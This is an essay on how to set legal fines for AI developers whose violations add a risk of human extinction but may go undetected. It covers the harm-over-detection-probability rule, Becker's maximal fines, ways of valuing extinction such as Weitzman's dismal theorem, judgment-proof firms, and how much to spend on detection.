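# Optimal penalties for catastrophic AI risk when violations may go undetected

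## The basic rule for setting a penalty

In the economics of law enforcement, the standard rule sets the fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of catching the offender. If inspectors find one polluting factory in ten, each factory they find should pay ten times the damage it did, so that polluters as a group pay for all the damage they do. The rule produces sensible fines for river pollution, speeding and unpaid tax because both the harm and the fine are moderate sums of money.

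The rule stops giving sensible answers when it is applied to the risk of human extinction from AI. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, according to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture. Suppose a government wants to fine a company for training a model that carries such a risk, but would detect only one such company in ten. Extinction Bounties, a website that proposes paying informants out of fines on dangerous AI work, values a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone now alive at $82 billion. Dividing that by the one-in-ten chance of detection gives a fine of $820 billion. If the chance of extinction is one in a thousand, the fine is $820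 trillion, and if the loss includes every generation that would otherwise have lived, the fine may have no upper limit.

Some economic work on AI safety does not address this problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, finds that audits and fines make developers invest more in safety, but its model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risk. Knowing why the rule works for other harms helps explain where it fails for catastrophes.

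### The fine when the chance of detection is fixed

The idea goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that a would-be offender weighs a fairly certain profit against an uncertain punishment, so the punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". Economists later gave the rule its modern form, which *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) derives from a few quantities.

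The harm, h, is the money value of the damage that an act does to others. Many dangerous acts do no damage most of the time, and for these h is the expected harm, which is the damage multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster counts as $100 million. The gain, g, is what the offender gets from the act, such as the money a developer saves by skipping a safety test. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the act is discovered and brought before an enforcer. If there is a trial, p includes the chance of a guilty verdict, so an agency that discovers a fifth of violations and wins half its cases has a p of 0.1. The fine is f.

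An offender who cares only about average outcomes compares the gain with the expected penalty, pf, and commits the act when g is larger than pf. Society, on this accounting, comes out ahead only when g is larger than h. The two conditions coincide when pf = h, which gives the rule:

f = h/p

To confirm this with calculus, let z(g) be the distribution of gains across potential offenders. Social welfare is the sum of g − h over everyone whose gain exceeds the expected penalty pf. Its derivative with respect to the fine is p(h − pf)z(pf), which is positive when pf is below the harm h and negative when it is above, so welfare peaks at f = h/p.

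Suppose skipping a safety test creates an expected harm of $100 million, and the state catches a tenth of the developers who skip it. The fine should be $100 million divided by 0.1, or $1 billion. A developer who would gain $60 million by skipping the test faces an expected penalty of $100 million, so it runs the test. A developer who would gain $150 million skips it, and society is $50 million better off. If the fine were only $100 million, the expected penalty would be $10 million, and the developer with $60 million to gain would also skip the test, at a net loss to society of $40 million.

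The rule therefore puts a price on the act rather than forbidding it. Some economists object to counting an offender's gain as a social benefit, and Polinsky and Shavell note that leaving the gain out supports stronger, possibly complete, deterrence.

Drunk driving illustrates the rule. According to a 1993 estimate, American police arrest about three in a thousand drunk drivers, and the expected harm from driving drunk was $47.77 in 1986 dollars. Dividing the harm by the arrest rate gives a fine of about $16,000, which is steep, but many drivers could pay it. The expected fine at the time was $12.82, roughly a quarter of the harm, although the threat of private lawsuits added some deterrence.

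The fine should also cover the state's cost of imposing it. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) shows that if imposing each fine costs the state k, the right fine is h/p + k, where h is the harm and p is the probability of detection. With a 50 percent chance of detection, $10,000 of pollution damage and $3,000 in costs for each fine, the polluter should pay $23,000. For a catastrophe, k is too small to matter.

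The state can fine the dangerous act (an act-based sanction) or wait and fine the damage (a harm-based sanction). If a substandard chemical tank has a 10 percent chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage, a $1 million fine for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million fine for the spill, provided the state always catches the owner. For extinction, only a fine for the act is possible, because nobody would be left to pay or collect a fine for the damage.

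Bentham scaled the punishment to the offender's profit rather than to the harm, so that it would outweigh the profit and stop the offence altogether. In the same notation, his fine has to exceed g/p. Where some offenders gain more than the harm they do, this rule and h/p lead to different outcomes, and h/p is easier to apply because the state needs to know only the harm. But where every possible gain is smaller than the harm, society wants nobody to commit the act, and any fine above the largest gain divided by p will achieve that, regardless of the size of the harm. If skipping a test could never earn a developer more than $200 million, and p is 0.1, a fine just over $2 billion deters everyone, whether the expected harm is $1 billion or $82 trillion.

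Extinction Bounties makes much the same point informally: it would not take an $82 billion fine to keep talented people with other career options away from forbidden AI work. I think this removes much of the absurdity, though less than it first appears to.

The gains from leading the AI industry may also be enormous. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, infers from the valuations of AI companies that their backers expect a very large market. A fine has to outweigh whatever share of that market a company could win by breaking the rules.

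### Becker's argument for the largest possible fine

Bentham took the chance of detection, p, as given. But a state also chooses p by deciding how many inspectors to hire. The economist Gary Becker worked out the consequences in a 1968 article, later reprinted in a collection as *Crime and Punishment* (1974).

His argument starts from the fact that detection uses up the time of police, inspectors, lawyers and judges, while a fine uses up almost nothing, because the public gains the money that the offender loses. Suppose the state doubles a fine that is below the most the offender could pay, and halves the detection probability. The expected penalty stays the same, so an offender who cares only about the expected penalty behaves as before, and the harm does not change. But the state spends less on detection. Since this step saves money each time, the state should repeat it until the fine can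 go no higher.

In the safety-test example, suppose each developer owns $10 billion. Raising the fine from $1 billion to $10 billion lets the state cut p from 0.1 to 0.01 while keeping the expected penalty at $100 million. If there are 1,000 sites and each inspection costs $1 million, the total cost of inspections falls from $100 million to $10 million. Becker wrote of lowering p "arbitrarily close to zero" and set no limit on the fine. Later writers pointed out that the offender's wealth, w, is the natural limit. Economists call a fine of that size a maximal fine.

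Polinsky and Shavell (1984) showed in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* that once the fine is at its maximum, the best p leaves some under-deterrence, meaning an expected penalty below the harm. If the state sets p so that pw equals h exactly, the people it only just deters would gain almost as much as the harm they would do, so society loses very little if they go ahead. Lowering p slightly lets them go ahead but saves more on inspections than society loses. In the example, the state might lower p from 0.01 to 0.009. Developers who gain between $90 million and $100 million would then skip the test, each at a net loss to society of at most $10 million.

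Cuts to detection spending should stop when the last dollar saved causes a dollar of net harm. At that point, h − pw, multiplied by the number of offences that one more dollar of detection would prevent, equals 1. With the fine already at its ceiling, a greater harm, h, raises this product, so more detection becomes worth buying. This qualifies the popular view of Becker's theory as a case for severe fines and hardly any policing.

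The case for tolerating some violations can disappear for the very worst harms, because it depends on some people gaining nearly as much as the harm they cause. If the largest possible gain is $2 billion and the expected harm is $82 billion, each violation costs society at least $80 billion, more than any saving on inspections could offset. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge in a footnote that when gains never exceed the harm, it may be best to set p high enough to deter everyone. A developer with $10 billion to lose and $2 billion to gain obeys the law only if p is at least 0.2, which is twenty times the detection rate in the earlier example.

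### What the argument assumes

Actual penalties differ greatly from the maximal fine that Becker's argument implies. One estimate cited by Polinsky and Shavell puts monetary sanctions on American corporations at 33 percent of the harm on average, excluding restitution, civil penalties and private suits. Many scholars consider the maximal fine unrealistic and have looked for the faulty premise behind it. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) survey the main candidates in *law, public enforcement of*, and the same issues arise in newer models. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies audits of people who game an automated decision system. In its model, a private firm chooses the heaviest penalty allowed and the least detection, as Becker's argument implies. When the model includes the harm to people the firm falsely accuses, a lower penalty can be best.

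The case for a maximal fine rests on five assumptions, and AI catastrophe strains each of them:

- Offenders are risk neutral, so a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion deters them exactly as much as a 10 percent chance of losing $1 billion. The people who run AI companies may dread ruin far more than this implies, or, if they are as overconfident as Trout suspects, far less.
- There is only one kind of violation. A developer can do anything from filing a report late to training a dangerous model in secret, and if both carry the maximal fine, the law gives no reason to stop at the late report.
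- Enforcers make no mistakes. A court that has to decide whether a company created a small chance of an unprecedented disaster will sometimes get it wrong, and a maximal fine would then ruin a developer that had complied.
- Offenders can pay the fine. A catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, and Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that it would exceed what any single state could remedy.
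- The detection probability does not depend on the fine. A developer facing ruin has a strong motive to hide its work, and a jury may balk at destroying a major company over a disaster that never happened.

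## Putting a money value on human extinction

To apply the rule h/p to extinction, a government needs a money value for extinction and the probability that a particular act would cause it. Economists have estimated the value by adding up the value of individual lives, by modelling how a society trades consumption against the risk of ruin, and by counting people not yet born. For a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, these methods give values from about half a billion dollars to infinity.

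### Multiplying lives by the value of a statistical life

Governments value safety by finding out what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that researchers can ask people directly what they would pay or infer it from their behavior. American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation currently uses a value of $13.7 million.

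Extinction Bounties multiplies a round figure of $10 million per person by the 8.2 billion people alive in April 2025. The total is $82 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. One millionth of that is about $82 billion, and dividing by a detection probability of 0.1 gives the $820 billion fine mentioned earlier. Extinction Bounties calls the $82 quadrillion a lower bound on the harm because it leaves out future generations.

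A one-in-a-million risk of human extinction exposes each person to a one-in-a-million risk of death. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth $10 per person, or $82 billion for the world's 8.2 billion people.

The value of a statistical life converts a risk of death into money, but the conversion holds only for small risks. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American output per person (about $85,000). Avoiding a 10 percent risk would be worth $1 million, which few people could pay.

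Using an American figure for everyone is also a problem, because people in poor countries have less money and would pay less for the same safety. A single value treats all lives as equal, which many would consider right, but the total no longer measures what the people at risk would pay.

Valuing extinction by expected deaths may also leave out the harm of everyone dying at once. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction causes the same number of expected deaths as a pollutant that is certain to kill 8,200 people scattered around the world, so both are valued at $82 billion. But a worker who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay expects their children, friends and country to carry on, so the wage doesn't measure what the worker would pay to protect them too. The manner of death may also matter. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher value for deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic.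 They point out that the American environmental regulator and the British Treasury have each recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths.

These doubts mostly suggest that $10 million a head is too low for extinction, though the limits on what people can pay suggest it is too high when the risk is large. The figure is still useful for setting a fine, because the fine is not meant to compensate anyone. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, value each expected death at about $9 million while accepting that no payment can make up for death. They argue that policy for such losses should concentrate on deterring whoever creates the risk.

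### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman started instead with what a whole society would give up to avoid ruin. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he found conditions under which that amount is infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem. It relies on one assumption about probabilities and another about how badly people want to avoid poverty.

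The assumption about probabilities is that extreme outcomes have a "fat tail", meaning their probability falls slowly as they get worse. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, illustrates this with two probability curves for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give an even chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of 10°C or more is 7 in 10 million on the thin-tailed curve and 1.4 percent, or 20,000 times as high, on the fat-tailed one. We cannot tell from data on ordinary outcomes which curve is right, because the two differ mainly in the extreme range, where there are no data.

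The other assumption concerns utility, the economist's measure of well-being. Weitzman uses a standard formula in which C is consumption, with today's level set at 1, and η measures risk aversion:

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

A common estimate of η is 2, which makes utility equal to −1/C. Halving consumption from 1 to 0.5 then lowers utility by 1, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers utility by 10. As consumption approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

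Weitzman then asks how much consumption a society would give up today for one guaranteed unit in the distant future. The answer depends on the average of C^(−η), the value of an extra unit to people who have C. Writing y for the logarithm of C, f(y) for its probability distribution and β for the discount on the future, the amount is:

β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

If y follows a normal distribution with a known spread, this is finite. But we don't know the spread and have to estimate it from a limited number of past observations. Allowing for that uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student's t-distribution, which has a fat tail. As y falls towards disaster, its probability shrinks only as a power of y, while e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the total is infinite, however many observations there are.

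Weitzman gets back to a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which society dies, and treating death as a finite loss. The minimum depends on a number he calls λ, which works like the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation, and is measured in multiples of consumption per person. λ is roughly 100 for an individual life, but Weitzman presumes it is much higher for civilisation and uses 1,000 as an example. Under the theorem, the amount a society should give up rises without limit as λ does.

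For human extinction, which either happens or does not, his formulas reduce to something simple. If η is 2 and the probability of extinction is q, the share of consumption that people would pay to remove the risk is:

λq / (1 + λq)

When q is 0.5 percent and λ is 1,000, the formula gives 83 percent of consumption, the figure in Weitzman's paper. When λ is 100, it gives 33 percent. For tiny risks, the result is almost the same as multiplying the value of life by the probability, so it agrees with the $82 billion above. For large risks, it levels off because nobody can pay more than they have.

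But a fine is meant to cover harm to others, so it may be more natural to ask how much those people would have to receive to accept the risk. In the same model, with λ at 180 (roughly $10 million divided by the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year), people would pay about 15 percent of a year's consumption to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk, but would require about 22 percent to accept it. Once the risk passes about 1 in 180, no amount of money is enough. With η at 2, even unlimited wealth would make life less than 1 percent better than it is now, so it cannot make up for a larger chance of losing life altogether. The harm can therefore be infinite even without fat tails, given an ordinary value of life and a probability well below the 5 percent that many AI researchers give for AI as a whole.

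### Objections to the theorem

The best-known criticism came from William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard economic models of climate change. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objects to letting utility fall without limit. If deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's utility function without the minimum implies that society should pay even if the chance of impact is one in 10 followed by a million zeros, whereas real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them is extremely expensive.

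Nordhaus also doubts that real tails are fat enough to produce an infinite answer. In a simplified version of the theorem, a fat tail does so only if risk aversion (η) is high relative to how quickly the tail thins out. Nordhaus measured the tail using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With a tail like the ones he found, η would have to be at least 4 for the answer to be infinite, which he considers higher than economists normally observe. But his data consist of wars, revolutions and commodity slumps that most people survived, so they are weak evidence about extinction.

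He also objects that the theorem describes the size of the loss but leaves out any policy that might reduce it, and this objection matters more for fines. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect how much a government spends on deflection. Similarly, a fine should reflect only the risk that the offender adds. If a developer's violation does not change the chance of extinction, its expected harm from extinction is zero, however terrible extinction would be.

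Weitzman anticipated the objection about infinity. He argued that capping the losses or cutting off the tail removes the infinity but leaves a very large number that depends on where the cap or cutoff is set. His reply is convincing for extinction. A finite λ makes the harm finite, but the harm is proportional to λ when the risk is small, and the value of λ for a civilisation cannot be inferred from wages in dangerous jobs.

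Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of disasters that might be as bad as the worst climate change, though he intuitively found climate change the most worrying. He was less concerned about asteroids because scientists know their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth; there is no comparable record for advanced AI.

### Counting only people now alive

Some researchers have avoided the most difficult questions by counting only the current population. Shulman and Thornley apply the methods that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so in a world of under 9 billion each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in it. They then value a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of such a catastrophe over a decade:

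- The cut saves 181,500 American lives on average, out of a population of 330 million.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, which leaves about $517 billion.

The measures they recommend against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion, which passes the test even on these cautious assumptions. If a life is valued at $11.8 million, the discount rate is 3 percent and the measures cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

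A value of $517 billion for one chance in a thousand implies an expected harm of $517 million for one chance in a million, about 160 times less than the $82 billion from Extinction Bounties. Most of the gap comes from whose lives count, since the world has about 25 times as many people as the United States. The lower value of life, the discounting and the survivors account for the rest. A national regulator therefore has to decide whether to count foreigners before it turns to more philosophical questions. There is a precedent for counting them, since the Biden administration included harm to other countries in its estimate of the damage from carbon emissions.

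Jones asks a slightly different question, which is how much a society should spend on reducing the risk from AI. As a comparison, he notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In his model, people choose between consuming now and spending to improve their chance of surviving. If s is the share of income they should spend, then:

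s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk and 180 years of consumption for the value of life, the right side is 1.8 percent.

Jones's full model gives much larger figures. The main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years, at most half of which spending can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Halving the risk lowers the figure to 8.3 percent, and doubling it raises the figure to 23.2 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds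 of the runs.

In the remaining third, the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Jones's spending figures therefore cannot serve as h. If safety research does not work, a society should not pay for it, but a developer who adds to the risk still does as much expected harm. A fine should be based on the values that go into Jones's model. At $10 million a person, a 1 percent risk to 330 million Americans is an expected harm of $33 trillion.

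Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a model that has no end date. They find that even when the risk of extinction is about 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid it.

### Counting future generations

Extinction also prevents future generations from being born. Jones tests what happens if people care about one future generation as large as the present one. He values a newborn's life at twice that of an average living American, who is about 40, so including that generation triples the total loss. In his main case, the best level of spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Tripling the loss in Extinction Bounties would raise the harm of a one-in-a-million risk from $82 billion to $246 billion.

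If the valuation includes future generations, the result depends largely on the discount rate. Suppose a new generation of 8.2 billion people arrives every 30 years, forever, and each life is worth $10 million at the time. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, all future generations together are worth 70 percent as much as the present one. At 1 percent they are worth nearly three times as much, at 0.1 percent about 33 times as much, and at zero their total value has no limit.

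Economists disagree about which discount rate is right. Discounting makes sense for money, because a dollar invested today will grow. It is harder to justify for lives, since at 3 percent a year a death 500 years from now would be valued at less than $4 today. Weitzman argues that when money cannot compensate for a loss, the rate should reflect only how much people prefer the present to the future for its own sake, and that a rate near zero is arguably right for ethical questions.

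Without discounting, the result depends on how many people would otherwise live in the future. Jones mentions writers who think there could be trillions. If there were one trillion, valued at $10 million each, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would have an expected harm of about $10 trillion. If the probability of detection were 0.1, the fine would be $100 trillion. But the more dangerous we believe later centuries will be, the fewer future people we should expect, and the less the future is worth. If every later century carried a 10 percent chance of extinction, humanity would last about nine more centuries on average, or about 30 generations. Extinction now would then be about 30 times worse than the deaths of everyone alive, rather than infinitely worse.

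Shulman and Thornley accept that future people may matter a great deal, but they oppose using them to set government policy. They argue that if losing future generations were an overwhelming loss, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and should build underground colonies whose residents never leave, which voters would reject. They also argue that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much. These are good reasons to leave future people out when setting a budget, where every dollar comes from taxpayers, but weaker reasons to leave them out when setting a fine, which falls on a company that could have avoided it by obeying the law.

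### Whether the loss should have an upper limit

Several of these methods give an infinite harm unless the loss has an upper limit. Economists call this assumption bounded utility.

One reason to put a finite value on extinction is practical. If extinction were infinitely bad, any act that might cause it would have infinite expected harm. A regulator could not set a fine for such an act, or punish a one-in-ten risk more severely than a one-in-a-billion risk. Behaviour also suggests a finite value, because people treat their own deaths as a finite loss when they cross roads or take dangerous jobs for modest rewards.

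One objection to limiting the total loss is that nobody knows where to set the limit, and the answer depends on it. Another is the odd implication that killing 80 billion people might be only slightly worse than killing 8 billion, because more deaths hardly increase a loss that is already close to its maximum.

Assigning each life a finite value avoids treating one death as an infinite loss, while still counting every additional victim. The total loss is finite as long as the number of people is finite or the future is discounted. This seems the better choice for setting fines, although the harm remains very large.

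Limits on the value of wealth also affect what society might gain from dangerous AI. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises earlier work by Jones, which finds that explosive economic growth could justify a risk of extinction only if extra wealth keeps improving lives to an unusual degree, or if AI also makes people live much longer. Otherwise the harm is larger than any gain from growth, and Bentham's rule, which needs only the offender's gain, is enough to set the fine.

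### Disagreement about the probability

Even if everyone agreed on the value of the loss, they would still disagree about its probability. In the large survey of AI researchers described earlier, the medians were 5 or 10 percent and the averages were above 10 percent. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, at 10 percent over a century. He multiplies a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a 20 percent chance that it leads to such a catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, estimated more than 10 percent by 2070. Growiec and Prettner use 1 percent, the bottom of the range, to represent the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Jones also starts from 1 percent, though only for the next decade or so.

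Shulman and Thornley report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 33 percent chance that the world's population will fall by at least a tenth, from any cause, within some five-year period before 2100.

All these estimates are fragile. Shulman and Thornley mention an earlier survey in which small changes in wording implausibly changed AI researchers' answers. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) identify a more basic problem in *Dark Speculation*. Nobody can list all the things that might go wrong with advanced AI, so there is no complete set of events to assign probabilities to. By contrast, researchers calculating the risk of liver damage from a new drug already know what liver damage is and what it costs. The paper proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurers then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The American government already does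 something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

Setting a fine is harder still, because the surveys cover the risk from AI as a whole, and a court would have to know how much one violation added. Suppose the total risk is 5 percent and a single skipped safety test accounts for one ten-thousandth of it. Skipping the test then adds a risk of 5 in a million, and at $10 million a life the expected harm is $410 billion. If it accounts for only one ten-millionth of the total, the harm is $410 million. A court could not tell from the estimates above which share is closer to the truth, so the violation's share of the risk may be the largest source of uncertainty in h for any fine on a single company.

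The table below shows the expected harm under each method for four levels of added risk. The top row scales Shulman and Thornley's estimate in proportion to the risk. The rows on paying and accepting use Weitzman's formulas, with λ at 180 and annual consumption at $56,000 per person. With a detection probability of 0.1, the fine would be ten times the expected harm.

| Method | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
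|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans now alive, $7 million each, discounted, 5 in 9 die | $517 million | $517 billion | $5.2 trillion | $52 trillion |
| All Americans, $10 million each | $3.3 billion | $3.3 trillion | $33 trillion | $330 trillion |
| Everyone now alive, $10 million each | $82 billion | $82 trillion | $820 trillion | $8.2 quadrillion |
| What everyone now alive would pay to remove the risk | $82 billion | $70 trillion | $295 trillion | $435 trillion |
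| What everyone now alive would require to accept the risk | $82 billion | $100 trillion | No finite amount | No finite amount |
| Everyone now alive and one future generation | $246 billion | $246 trillion | $2.5 quadrillion | $25 quadrillion |
| One trillion future people, no discounting | $10 trillion | $10 quadrillion | $100 quadrillion | $1 quintillion |
| Unlimited loss from extinction | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

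## Fines larger than an offender can pay, and attitudes to risk

Most of the expected harms in that table exceed the value of any company, even before a court divides them by the detection probability, p. Let W be the offender's wealth, V the money value of what extinction would destroy, and r the risk of extinction that the violation adds. The expected harm is rV, so the standard fine is rV/p. The offender can pay it only if it is no larger than W, which means:

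r ≤ pW/V

The limit is low even for an extremely valuable company. Suppose an AI developer is worth $1.75 trillion. If p is 0.1 and V is $82 quadrillion, the figure for everyone now alive, the developer could pay the fine only if its violation added a risk of at most about two in a million. Counting only American lives raises the limit to 53 in a million, and counting a trillion future people lowers it to one in 57 million. Even if the state caught every violator, the limit for everyone now alive would be only 21 in a million.

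Market value also overstates how much a state could raise by seizing a company. Shareholders pay for future profits, which depend on staff and customers who might leave once the state took over. If the state could raise only a fifth of the $1.75 trillion, the limit would fall to about four in ten million. But deterrence depends on what the owners lose, which would still be the full $1.75 trillion.

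When detection is unlikely, the fine needed to deter even a modest harm can exceed the offender's assets. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) describes a firm with $100,000 of assets that could prevent $25,000 of pollution damage by spending $10,000. The state catches only 5 percent of polluters, so the standard fine is $500,000. The firm can lose at most $100,000, so its expected penalty is $5,000 and polluting is cheaper than prevention. The firm could easily pay a $25,000 tax collected every time it caused the damage.

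### Offenders who cannot pay for the harm

Economists call an offender judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay what it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how such offenders behave. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like a liability of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose only $100 million. Once the plant is running, the utility may also spend too little on safety.

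In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. The social goal is to minimise the cost of care plus the expected damage. A risk-neutral, judgment-proof injurer instead minimises the cost of care plus its own expected loss, and it can lose no more than its assets.

The difference in care can be large. Suppose an AI disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, and its probability is 1 percent divided by (1 + x), where x is safety spending in millions of dollars. The best level of spending is $99 million, which cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000. A developer with $10 billion to lose would spend only $9 million and leave the risk at 1 in 1,000.

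Liability for negligence does somewhat better than liability for every accident, because a developer that takes the required care owes nothing. In this example, a developer with $250 billion to lose would spend the full $99 million to avoid being found negligent. If it had to pay for every disaster, it would spend that much only if it had at least $1 trillion to lose.

Shavell considers several remedies, including compulsory insurance, which a later section covers. Another is for the government to allow only companies with a minimum level of assets to do dangerous work. He objects that this would shut out some companies that should be allowed to operate. A chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage but have an expected harm of only $100,000, and its owner might be able to pay the $100,000 but not the millions. Shavell (2005) repeats this objection in *Minimum asset requirements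 and compulsory liability insurance*. An asset requirement that covered the whole loss from extinction, $82 quadrillion, would amount to a ban because no one has that much.

Courts can also make a parent company liable for its subsidiary. This reduces the risk if the parent has assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. Without such a rule, a wealthy company has a reason to move its most dangerous work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

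### Punishing the act instead of the harm

Harm-based sanctions are useless against extinction and weak even against disasters that the courts would survive. In an example from Shavell (2003), *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, an act brings the offender a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing 1,000 of harm. If the state punishes only when harm occurs, the offender needs assets of at least 500 to be deterred, because a 10 percent chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. If the state always punishes the act, assets of 50 are enough.

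When the fine equals the offender's entire wealth, W, an act-based sanction has an expected value of pW, where p is the probability that the state detects the violation. A harm-based sanction has an expected value of W times the probability of a disaster, even if the state always traces the culprit. The act-based sanction therefore deters more whenever the violation is more likely to be detected than to cause a disaster. If a company is worth $1.75 trillion and its violation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the expected harm-based penalty is $1.75 billion. With a detection probability of 0.1, the expected act-based penalty is $175 billion.

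Polinsky and Shavell add that the choice between punishing dangerous acts and punishing harm also depends on what the state can observe. Inspectors may find it easier to check an oil tanker's holding tanks than to discover which ship leaked, but police can identify a driver who crashes more easily than one who speeds. They also note that actual damage is often easier to measure than expected damage, which favours harm-based sanctions. Shavell similarly argues that when offenders understand the danger of their acts better than the state does, the state should usually wait and punish the harm.

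AI developers probably know more about their models than regulators do. But a state cannot wait until extinction happens to punish developers, so it has to punish acts whose danger it can only estimate roughly. It can partly avoid this difficulty by basing the fine on something other than the harm.

### Making violations unprofitable

Bentham's rule, described earlier, is enough when every possible gain is smaller than the expected harm, because society then wants no violations at all. The expected penalty only has to exceed the offender's gain:

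pf > g

Since the fine cannot exceed W, the state can reach this target whenever the gain is less than pW. If p is 0.1, a company worth $1.75 trillion would obey the law unless it gained at least $175 billion by breaking it. This holds even for a violation that adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction, for which the standard formula gives a fine of $820 trillion.

The weakness of basing the penalty on the offender's gain is that the state has to estimate that gain. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, consider a case where offenders are always caught and the court tries to take away exactly what they gained. If an act brings in $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950, the offender keeps $50 and goes ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If the penalty is instead set equal to the harm, a small error in estimating the harm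 hardly matters, because the penalty is still far larger than the gain.

In one illustration, a million people have gains and harms that each range from $1 to $100. When the court can misjudge both amounts by up to $1, penalties equal to the gain reduce social welfare by 32 percent compared with perfect enforcement, while penalties equal to the harm reduce it by less than 1 percent. Harm-based penalties remain better even when the court can misjudge the harm by up to $25, reducing welfare by 4 percent, compared with 35 percent for gain-based penalties.

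This is a strong argument against a fine that only just cancels the gain, but a state can set the fine much higher. If it estimates the gain at $1 billion and p is 0.1, a $30 billion fine still deters a violation when the true gain is nearly $3 billion. If no violation is worth allowing, the higher fine does society no harm, provided that courts do not punish innocent developers.

Some existing penalties are too small to deter a calculating offender when detection is poor. American racketeering law, for example, allows fines of up to twice an offender's gross profits. On its own, the maximum fine deters such an offender only if the chance of having to pay it is above one half.

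*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which a company trains a cheaper AI model on the outputs of a leading one, a practice called distillation. The more the company copies, the more likely the leader is to detect it. Whatever price the leader charges, some finite penalty is again enough to stop the copying completely. Where detection is unreliable, the paper proposes that the leader instead release a cheap copy of its own to compete with the imitator. Stopping the copying with a penalty removes a competitor, which lets the leader charge monopoly prices. The copier must also be able to pay the penalty, and a small company may not own enough.

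### How much to spend on detection

When the standard fine exceeds W, the state sets the fine at W, and a higher value of extinction cannot raise it any further. V then affects only how much the state should spend on detection. The condition for the best p from Polinsky and Shavell, described earlier, can be written as:

(h − pW) × (extra violations prevented by raising p) = extra cost of raising p

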